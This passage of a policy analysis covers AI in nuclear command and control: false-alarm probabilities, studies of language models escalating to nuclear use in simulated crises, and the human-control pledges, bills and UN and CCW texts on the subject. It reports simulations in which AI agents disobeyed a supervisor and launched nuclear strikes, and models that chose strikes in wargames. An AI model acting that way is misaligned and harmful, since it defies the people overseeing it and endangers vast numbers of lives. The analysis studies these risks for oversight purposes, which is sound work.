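The value of a warning depends on how rare attacks are. In this example all the inputs are invented. The chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99 percent of attacks, and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. The probability that an alert is genuine is

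P(attack | alert) = (0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 percent. As with the software that looked for fighters in a town, false alarms far outnumber the real cases.

Suppose the system also has a second check, such as a radar, that confirms 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 percent of false alarms. If the radar's errors are independent of the satellite's, a confirmed alert is genuine about half the time. But if the radar's software repeats the satellite's error half the time and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the rest, it confirms 50.5 percent of all false alarms, and a confirmed alert is genuine only about 2 percent of the time.

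| Over 100 million days | Real attacks reported | False alarms reported | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| With an independent check | 98 | 100 | About 50% |
| With a check that repeats half the errors | 98 | 5,050 | About 2% |

AI could create such shared errors if two models learn from the same simulated attacks or are built by the same contractor. Even if the sensors are independent, a fusion system can create shared errors by merging their data into one picture before anyone has compared the separate readings.

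A more accurate system can therefore leave a country worse off. Suppose AI cuts the satellite's false alarms tenfold, to one day in 100,000, but the radar now repeats half of them. A confirmed false alarm would then occur about once in 540 years, compared with about once in 2,700 years with the older satellite and an independent radar.

Testing cannot easily show whether the real numbers are this good. Showing that false alarms occur on fewer than one day in 10,000 would take about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years, by the rule of thumb for error-free trials. Engineers can replay old recordings much faster, but the recordings may not contain the next unexpected fault, such as a misplaced training tape.

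### Manipulated evidence and shorter decisions

The calculation also shows why the same alert is more dangerous in a crisis. If the chance of an attack that day were one in a thousand instead of one in a million, a single alert would be genuine about 91 percent of the time. A leader who believed the chance was one in a thousand when it was really one in a million would be just as convinced by an alert that was about 99 percent likely to be false.

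An enemy, or a third party that wants a war, could try to create that belief. As Dnes.bg recounts, a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms circulated weeks after Russia's 2022 invasion. In 2023 another fake led people to believe that President Putin had announced full mobilisation. Dumbacher worries that a fake could persuade the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy is about to strike first. Neither video came close to that, and a government has better sources than social media. But even a fake that never gets inside a warning computer could do harm by making a later false alarm more believable.

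AI could also leave less time to find a mistake. Correll told an intelligence conference in August 2026 that adversaries might use AI to speed up targeting in ways that leave less time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, warns that the faster pace of a country's own AI may weaken human oversight of key decisions and the plans behind them.

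The danger from a false alarm depends on a country's nuclear forces. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to find, so a government may plan to launch them on warning, before the attacking warheads arrive. It then has minutes to judge an alert that may be false. A government that relies on hidden submarines can wait for the first explosion and still retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that getting rid of silo missiles would reduce the danger from false alarms, with or without AI. Supporters of silos reply that silos force an enemy to use hundreds of warheads to destroy them. A reviewer can't judge warning software without knowing whether the country plans to launch on warning.

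### Fear of a disarming strike

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if it is never used in nuclear command. Submarines and mobile launchers discourage a first strike because an attacker cannot expect to find them all. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan warn in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that AI could improve both the tracking of mobile launchers and the guidance of conventional missiles that might destroy them. A country that expected to lose its launchers would have a reason to use them early.

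A disarming strike, however, has to be nearly perfect. Suppose that AI gives an attacker a 90 percent chance of locating each enemy submarine at a given moment, and that each search succeeds or fails independently. Against four submarines, the chance of finding them all is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. The chance that at least one survives to retaliate is therefore about one in three, a risk that few leaders would accept. A country with only one submarine on patrol, as Britain normally has, would be much more exposed, because that submarine would have only a 10 percent chance of staying hidden.

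Submarines may stay hard to track even with AI, which can find faint patterns in sensor data but cannot recover a signal that no sensor recorded. But the country that owns the submarines does not know how well its rival can track them. If it fears that its rival can track them well, it may let more officers authorise a launch or accept weaker evidence of an attack before launching. Tracking technology could therefore raise the risk of war even if it doesn't work, as long as the other side believes it does.

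The New Republic describes a related danger in "left of launch" operations, which disable enemy missiles before they take off. Intelligence from AI that seems to show exactly where the missiles are could tempt a leader to attack them first. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a scenario in which an AI has authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the same satellites served nuclear forces, the country that owned them might take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.

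### Language models in simulated crises

Real warning data are secret, so outside researchers have tested commercial language models, which are easier to obtain, in fictional crises. Such models might one day summarise intelligence or draft options for a leader.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. In each game, copies of one model played eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran the game ten times for each of five models in each of three starting situations. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 percent for a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. That version's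 output for one strike included the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. To imitate accidents, a rule occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

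At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because the accident rule had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it chose. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

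GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne concedes that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. Even so, testing only open-ended games would have made the model seem far more restrained than it was.

The language of a prompt and instructions about which language to reason in can also change how often a model launches a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons and launching guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, it launched in 93 percent of runs when ordered to do all its reasoning in English and in 37 percent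 when ordered to reason in Japanese. Four other models, including GPT-5.2, launched nearly every time in any language.

The largest study has the least alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. But when asked each question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

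| Study | Design | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight nations, 14 turns | 0 to about 7% of actions, by model |
| Payne | Two rival powers, many turns | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| Touchent | One move, no possible retaliation | 0 to 100% of runs, by model, situation and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice answer per scenario | Under 2% of escalation answers |

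### What a game with no real stakes can show

GPT-5.2, which took part in three of these studies, used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games in Payne's tournament, in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs, and in under 2 percent of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. The rates differ because the studies measured different things and their designs made nuclear use more or less attractive, not because the model became more or less warlike.

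Part of the gap comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games averaged about 31 across both players. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap comes from the rules. Touchent's prompt included the line "Your leadership expects you to WIN", and nobody in the game could retaliate. He presented it as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues left out options such as private signalling or asking for more information.

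The usual objection to war games is that players risk nothing, whereas a real president might lose family, city and country. This is a serious problem for games with human players, but less so for software, which would have nothing to lose in a real crisis either. Payne suggests that having nothing to lose may partly explain his results, because fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The more important difference between a game and a real crisis is that the game's designer writes the goals, the options and the deadline. In a real headquarters, officers would write different instructions, and a leader could ignore the software's answer.

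A wargame can disprove a claim that a model never recommends nuclear use, and it can show test designers that a deadline or a change of language alters the model's advice. It can't estimate the chance of a nuclear war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which AI agents disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. It concludes that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if armed forces deployed such models today. That conclusion goes too far, because the simulations don't test how states enforce agreements, but they are a good reason not to connect an agent to a launch system.

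In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) conclude the opposite, that calls to restrict these models are premature. They reran part of Rivera's game with one small model. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by 48 percent, and asking it to think about de-escalation first cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear strikes. This shows that users can easily influence the advice, though a user who wanted aggressive advice could presumably get it just as easily. The game also still escalated by its last day under both changes, and the researchers did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals.

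For a headquarters, the variation in a model's answers may be a bigger problem than their average level of aggression. An officer who asks once and gets a cautious answer can't tell whether the next run would have produced a proposal for a nuclear threat. Asking five times would show how much the answers vary, but even if all five matched, they would not be independent opinions because they came from the same model.

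### The case that AI would lower the risk

People who favour AI in nuclear command can point to the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, which came from systems without AI. In each case, safety depended on a few tired people making a good judgment in minutes, and it would still depend on that if AI were kept out. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in October 2024 that AI would "improve our deterrence posture". An enemy does have less reason to attack if it expects the attack to be detected and answered.

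Better warning is the most valuable possible benefit. Software could compare a suspicious flash with years of recorded sunlight, fires and space launches, and resolve conflicting signals faster than officers can. It would help most as an extra check on alarms. If an AI with its own sensor data could cancel 90 percent of false alarms but could not raise an alert itself, false alarms from the single system in the invented example would fall from once in 27 years to once in about 270. The AI might also cancel an alert about a real attack, which would be a grave danger for a country that must launch on warning but a much smaller one for a country whose submarines can retaliate later.

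Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If officers need five minutes to assess an alert and software needs one, the president gains four minutes to ask questions, call the other government or wait for radar data. This helps only if the military leaves those minutes to the president. Commanders could instead promise a quicker launch, and rivals who feared this might speed up their own procedures.

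The use of AI for maintenance is easier to accept. Software could help technicians replace parts of a missile or warhead in time by predicting which are about to fail. A missed fault could still cause an accident, but technicians can inspect the part themselves, and they usually have days rather than minutes to do so.

AI that detects intruders in the command network, or reroutes messages when an attack destroys a relay station, would give a president more confidence that an order could still get through later. That removes one reason to launch early or to let distant commanders launch on their own authority. But the same security software could misclassify a genuine order as an intrusion and block it, so crews would need another way to receive and check orders.

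*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* adds that AI could strengthen human control by helping to guard access to the weapons. It also lists conditions that make a use less risky: the stakes are low, civilian companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, testers can tell whether it is right, and operators can isolate a failure and limit the damage. Predictive maintenance meets most of these conditions, but missile warning meets very few because the stakes are extremely high and a president may have to act before anyone can check whether the software is right.

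## Writing a rule for AI in nuclear decisions

No treaty in force mentions the use of AI in nuclear command. Governments have made political pledges instead. Some cover only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the warnings and advice that lead up to it.

### What binds governments now

The closest thing to a binding duty is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union each committed to maintaining arrangements against the accidental or unauthorised use of their nuclear weapons. It has no expiry date, and Russia inherited the Soviet obligations. A lawyer could argue that connecting unreliable software to a launch system would breach it. But each side has to improve its arrangements only "as it deems necessary", so in practice each judges its own compliance.

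Other nuclear treaties offer less. According to the Arms Control Association, New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026. It limited the number of weapons, not how governments decide to use them. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty does not cover command systems. Its members meet every few years to review it, and the 2026 conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). It was the third review in a row to fail. An agreed text would not have changed the treaty, but it could have committed all five nuclear powers the treaty recognises to the same wording on AI.

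Three of those powers had offered such words at the previous review. In a working paper of July 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The pledge has no legal force. Its most useful word is "informing". A report of incoming missiles informs the decision, so the pledge should cover warning software as well as the launch order. "Involvement" is much weaker, since an officer who forwards a model's output to the president is involved. Su and colleagues note that the three states also promised in the paper to give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do.

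The United States put the sentence on human control into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it before the launch in November because consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The wording returned in 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from an international summit on military AI. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint.

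On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement is also non-binding and is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it does not cover what informs the decision. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but no nuclear commitment from it has become public. In October 2026, India's delegate at the UN similarly said that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*.

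In the fiscal 2025 NDAA, the U.S. Congress adopted a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". Only Congress can repeal the statement, but it carries no penalty and no limit on spending. The principle applies after the president has decided, so it protects the role of the crews who carry out the order but does not regulate the software used to warn the president of an attack.

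The United States had a stricter rule until June 2026, when Donald Trump rescinded the framework that accompanied Biden's 2024 security memorandum. The framework barred agencies from removing the human from actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions.

### The UN resolution and the states that opposed it

Six countries without nuclear weapons put forward the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear decisions in October 2025. They were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico (UN, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025), and others joined later. The General Assembly adopted the text on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to UN records.

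The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Despite the word "demands", the Assembly can only recommend these measures. It put the subject on its 2026 agenda, which ensured a debate but not a second resolution, and there was no known vote on a successor text by early December.

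Every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The United States voted no. Its best-known objection was to a companion resolution on military AI in general, which its delegation said risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the nuclear vote as part of the same outlook.

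The resolution gives governments that rely on nuclear weapons other reasons to hesitate. Britain and France had promised human control over "critical" actions, while the resolution demands it over whole systems, including radios and maintenance software. The resolution also links AI to disarmament by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

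The divide was just as clear a year later, when the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for its members, called on nuclear powers to ensure human control. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, where the parties made the call on 4 December 2026. The parties' wording is still worth copying because it names "early warning systems" alongside command, control and communications. Resolution 80/23 does not mention early warning, so a government could argue that its warning satellites are a separate system.

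### Russia and Perimeter

Russia has joined none of the pledges described above and opposed the 2025 resolution. American officials have urged it to promise that people will control nuclear decisions, so far with little public result. Russia has not publicly ruled out automating a launch, though this does not show that it plans to do so.

Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, and from the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed several of them for *The Dead Hand* (2009). In their account, the Soviet Union put the system on duty in 1985. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the General Staff, the crew in its bunker could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the remaining missiles. According to Hoffman, Soviet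 planners considered a version without the crew and rejected it.

In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Nobody outside the Russian government can reliably say whether the crew still makes the final decision, or whether any part of the system now uses AI. The evidence does not support describing Perimeter as a machine that can destroy the world by itself.

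A version of the Soviet system without the crew would have needed only a simple fixed rule to launch if there were explosions and no contact. A ban that mentions only "artificial intelligence" might therefore miss a machine that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision.

### Three places to draw the line

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act would keep AI and autonomous weapons out of any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association traces the idea to a 2023 bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck. That bill proposed denying federal funds for any autonomous weapon that launched a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The new text is a direct ban, so it does not depend on what counts as "meaningful".

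The U.S. Senate text of Senator Gillibrand's bill goes further and would bar the Pentagon from using AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" or to execute a launch. A wider rule would also cover the software that detects attacks and advises leaders, but no American bill covers it fully.

Three hypothetical systems show the difference. An automatic launcher fires missiles when its sensors report nuclear explosions and headquarters stops answering. A system that advises on retaliation displays "Retaliate with option 3: 92 percent". A warning model merges all satellite and radar data into one assessment, which is the only evidence the president sees.

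| Rule | Automatic launcher | Retaliation adviser | Warning model as sole evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI from the launch decision | Forbidden, unless lawyers say a person decided in advance | Allowed | Allowed |
| Also ban it from choosing targets | Forbidden if it counts as AI | Unclear if its options include targets; otherwise allowed | Allowed |
| Also regulate warning and advice | Forbidden | Forbidden or restricted, depending on the terms | Forbidden as sole evidence |

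The Senate committee's word "decision" leaves room for argument even about the launcher, because a government could say that the president made the decision when he switched the system on and that the machine only carried it out. Gillibrand's "execution" closes that gap, but her ban might also remove one of the safer uses of AI, since software that reroutes a genuine launch order around a destroyed relay station arguably helps to execute the launch. Her exception for cybersecurity would protect software that stops hackers, but probably not software that responds to bomb damage. A drafter could avoid both problems by requiring a human order for each particular launch and not restricting the relay equipment.

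The adviser is harder to classify under her bill. If officers selected the targets in option 3 when they wrote it years ago, the tool selected only the option. But choosing between two lists of targets has much the same effect as choosing the targets. The developer could also remove the options and have the tool display only "Retaliate". That would put the tool clearly outside the targeting ban but keep its most dangerous advice.

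A targeting ban still serves a separate purpose. In a crisis, a president chooses among plans that staff prepared long before, so even a careful decision can rest on an error in those plans. The case against the ban is that planners usually have months to check their work, and software might help them find a smaller weapon that would destroy the same target and kill fewer people. This favors requiring human checks on planning over a ban. The argument is weaker for mobile launchers, which staff may have to find and target within minutes.

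Two sections of Gillibrand's bill also conflict. One bans the use of AI to select nuclear targets or execute a launch. The other lists the same uses among "high-consequence" applications, which the Pentagon may deploy if a senior official approves them in writing. A court or an official would probably follow the ban, but the bill should make this explicit. The drafters could remove these uses from the approval list or state that the ban applies regardless of any approval.

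The bill contains the beginnings of a rule on warning and advice. Its definition of high-consequence AI mentions nuclear command, control and communications, but the uses that the Secretary must designate do not include warning or advice on launching. If he chose to designate them, an accountable person would have to receive "relevant information necessary to understand the basis for significant system outputs", but only "to the extent technically feasible". Providing that information is least feasible for models whose developers cannot explain their outputs.

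### Why giving the order is not enough

Suppose the warning model mistakes a test rocket for an attack. The commander at the headquarters receives the warning and tells the president that missiles will land in 20 minutes. The president consults the defence secretary and the chairman of the joint chiefs, who have both read the same warning. They agree with the commander, but all three are relying on one source. The president then personally orders a launch, so the military has complied with a rule that only a human may decide to launch.

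To reject the model's assessment, the president would need evidence from another source or some knowledge of how the model goes wrong, and enough time to use either. A rule about who gives the order doesn't change how many false alarms reach the president or what share of them the president believes, and the number of mistaken launches depends on both.

Suppose ten false alarms reach presidents over a very long period. If each president also hears from radar crews who have detected nothing, presidents might doubt nine of the alarms and stand down. If engineers merge the radar data into the AI model's output and the crews no longer report separately, presidents might doubt perhaps only two. Mistaken launches would rise from one to eight, even though both cases require human approval.

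Another fault in the retaliation adviser is that its 92 percent is ambiguous. It might be the chance that the attack is real, the chance that option 3 would destroy its targets, or the share of simulated crises in which retaliation scored best under the developers' criteria. The first two are estimates of fact, but the third includes a judgment about how many deaths are acceptable. A president in a hurry could easily read any of them as a reason to launch.

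Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, said at a forum in New York in November 2026 that governments using AI have to track their own systems' behaviour as well as interpret other countries' intentions (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). He accepted that AI could identify threats more accurately. Both claims can be true, because a model can be right more often than officers are and still leave a president unable to recognise when it is wrong.

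### Conditions for warning and advice

An independent warning channel would give the president a second report to compare with the AI model's. The United States has long sought confirmation of an attack from two kinds of sensor, typically infrared satellites and ground radar. A rule could require that the president hear both reports separately and that people or conventional software interpret at least one of them. Drafters can exclude machine learning by name, which would answer engineers who object that every modern radar depends on software and that the boundary of "AI" is blurred. Fixed signal processing would still be allowed because engineers better understand how it fails.

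The harder objection is that an enemy might destroy the radars first. If the rule then forbade any response, it would reward that attack. The rule should therefore require officers to tell the president that the second report is missing and why, and leave the decision to the president.

Disclosure is the least burdensome of the possible conditions. Officers would have to say which conclusions came from a model, what the sensors show, and whether anyone disagrees. If software contributes to everything, a general label soon becomes meaningless, so the duty should apply only to statements that an attack is under way or that a particular response is advisable. Each disclosure could take a few seconds. It would not help a president who has never thought about how such models fail, which is a reason to include AI errors in the exercises that presidents and their staff hold.

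Even a short minimum review time could change nuclear strategy. A president who wants to launch silo missiles before a Russian strike hits them probably has less than ten minutes to decide, after allowing time to detect and assess the attack and send out the order. A statutory minimum of 15 minutes would therefore rule out launching on warning. Critics of launching on warning would welcome this, but they should propose it openly, since supporters will notice. The president's lawyers would also argue that Congress cannot tell a commander-in-chief how long to think.

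The Senate committee's draft act would reinforce a ban on reducing the alert level of American land-based missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*. The bill would keep AI out of the launch decision but preserve one source of the time pressure that makes a president rely on software. Supporters of keeping missiles on alert argue that a country that lowers its alert level may have to raise it again in a crisis, which could look like preparation for an attack. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off alert.

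A rule that applied only to the president's staff would be more achievable. It could forbid officers to recommend a launch until they have checked the second sensor, and require them to leave any minutes saved by faster analysis for the president to deliberate. The 2022 pledge on giving leaders sufficient time already supports such a rule in principle.

The last condition is that the system should fall back to a state in which nothing launches if a model crashes, a sensor stops reporting or two data sources conflict. Nuclear engineers face a permanent tension between ensuring that weapons always work when a president orders their use and ensuring that they never work otherwise. An enemy might deliberately cause a fault to block retaliation, so the fallback should stop the machine from acting but still let people send an authenticated order by another route.

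A clause that combines these conditions might read:

> No automated system, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence, may start the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. Each launch requires its own order from the president or the president's lawful successor. No automated system may recommend to that person whether to use nuclear weapons. Officers who report an attack must give the findings from two kinds of sensor separately, and the findings from at least one kind must be interpreted without machine learning. The officers must state which conclusions came from a model, what evidence is missing and who disagrees. A failed sensor, model or communications link must not by itself count as evidence of an attack.

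The third sentence would ban the retaliation adviser altogether. In published war games, models gave different advice depending on the deadline, the language and the run, and a president can't tell in ten minutes which kind of answer the software has given. That is a reason for the ban even if, as the adviser's supporters could argue, a calm second opinion might prevent a war as easily as start one. Staff could still use such tools in exercises and planning, where they have time to question the output. Software that only calculates when missiles will land would remain legal.

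### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

The most serious argument against the clause is that an enemy might destroy the government before anyone can give an order. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made this argument in their 2019 essay *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They wrote that faster and stealthier missiles were leaving less time to detect an attack, decide and respond, and suggested that the United States might need an automated response system that uses AI.

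Opponents should take their argument seriously. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, but once a country's leaders and cities are gone, retaliation saves no one, and the surviving officers might refuse to kill millions of people for nothing. An enemy that expects them to refuse has less to fear, whereas a machine would retaliate automatically. Yarynich also thought Perimeter made war less likely, because a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real.

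Yarynich's point supports a secure ability to retaliate rather than an automatic one, since people still had to take the last step in Perimeter as he described it. Submarines also keep retaliation possible after an attack. Each British prime minister writes a sealed letter telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed, and a human commander opens it. Britain would have to adapt the clause, because such a letter is an order given in advance. The United States has a long line of succession and airborne command posts so that someone with authority survives.

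Leaving the decision to people makes retaliation less certain, but an attacker would need to be almost sure that every surviving commander would refuse, and few governments would risk their cities on that assumption.

An automatic launch system would also have to distinguish a government that had been destroyed from one that had only lost communications. A cyberattack, a solar storm or a failed relay station could cut communications, and a faulty sensor could falsely indicate explosions. Even if the chance of a mistaken launch were only one in a thousand each year, the chance over 40 years would be about 4 percent. The extra deterrence would have to justify taking that risk throughout peacetime.

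The alternative, giving launch authority to more officers, also carries risk, because each additional person who can launch without the president might do so by mistake or without permission. Governments can reduce that risk by requiring two or more people to agree and by releasing the authority only in a crisis. They already know how to test these kinds of safeguards.

### Would a rule bind only the careful?

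A country has reason to ban automatic launch even if its rivals automate their systems in secret, though some officials will object that it gains nothing by restricting its own. A rival's automatic launcher would make the world more dangerous, but building a second one would not make the first less likely to malfunction. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a country keeps its promise to restrict its systems, which is a good reason to choose rules that a country would want to follow even if nobody else did. Rules requiring independent sensors and honest briefings fit this description because they help protect the government that adopts them from launching on a false alarm and suffering the retaliation.

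The objection is stronger for warning and advice. If a rival can plan and strike faster with AI, a government that insists on separate reports may have less time to protect its silo missiles. A country with hidden submarines can accept the delay, but one that depends on a few missiles at known sites will probably resist any rule beyond a ban on automatic launch.

Publishing which sensors must agree could reveal to an enemy what to jam, so Congress could put the general duties in public law and the technical details in a classified annex. The defence committees and an independent test office could inspect both. The public law would still require the president to hear more than one account of an attack and forbid any machine to launch in the president's place.

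## Reaching and verifying an international agreement

A national rule does not bind the country's rivals, but an international agreement could bind several countries at once. The main attempt to reach one on autonomous weapons is taking place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

### How the CCW makes rules

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text sets out procedures, and separate protocols limit particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Members adopted the newest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

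Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports criticism that this gives determined opponents a veto in practice and tends to produce weak texts or none. A government that dislikes a protocol could let the others adopt it and then decline to join. It may still prefer to block the protocol, because a treaty with a hundred members puts pressure on states outside it. Allies may refuse to join operations that use the forbidden weapon, and companies may stop supplying parts for it.

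Consensus also keeps the United States, Russia, China and India in the talks, because the other members cannot outvote them. Singapore's delegate argued in September 2026 that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states with significant capabilities in these weapons.

### The text of September 2026

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up the expert group in 2016. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles. In 2023 they gave the experts a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The report is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons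 talks in Geneva*.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary in EJIL: Talk! by the lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the adopted definition. The definition covers a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by the person operating it. Like the December 2025 draft, it is based on what the weapon can do.

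Sari's main concern is the phrase "operating together". A June 2026 draft referred to "functionally integrated" components, meaning those the weapon needs to work. That wording excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a radar or an analysis program might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it can feed data to one, and states might then have to put it through a weapons review. Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. A drafter who borrows the definition would do better to restore "functionally integrated".

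The text requires "control and human judgement" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control or setting any standard beyond existing law, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On those readings, an officer could launch a munition that has no data link and count her choices before launch as indirect control. A firmer draft from November 2024 would have prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

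Türkiye's statement also shows that the group sidestepped the dispute over "shall" and "should" by using "must" in at least six paragraphs. Türkiye accepted "must" only as a description of existing duties.

Several provisions disappeared or became weaker near the end of the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the changes to states including Russia and the United States. An ICRC working paper (2026) describes what the July draft contained.

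| Subject | Before the final session | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Express prohibition on use | Weaker, according to Brazil |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required | No mention; users must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
| Applicable law | International law in general | International humanitarian law |
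| Design and development | Mentioned | No mention |
| Ethical considerations | Mentioned | No mention |

France listed other gaps, including legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and the content of tests. The United States agreed that reviews of modified systems need more work. This gap is serious for any weapon that depends on software, because an update can turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one.

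### The UN vote and the Review Conference

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, and the other 16 UN members did not vote. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

The result overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. In November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. By early September, 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, had called for negotiations.

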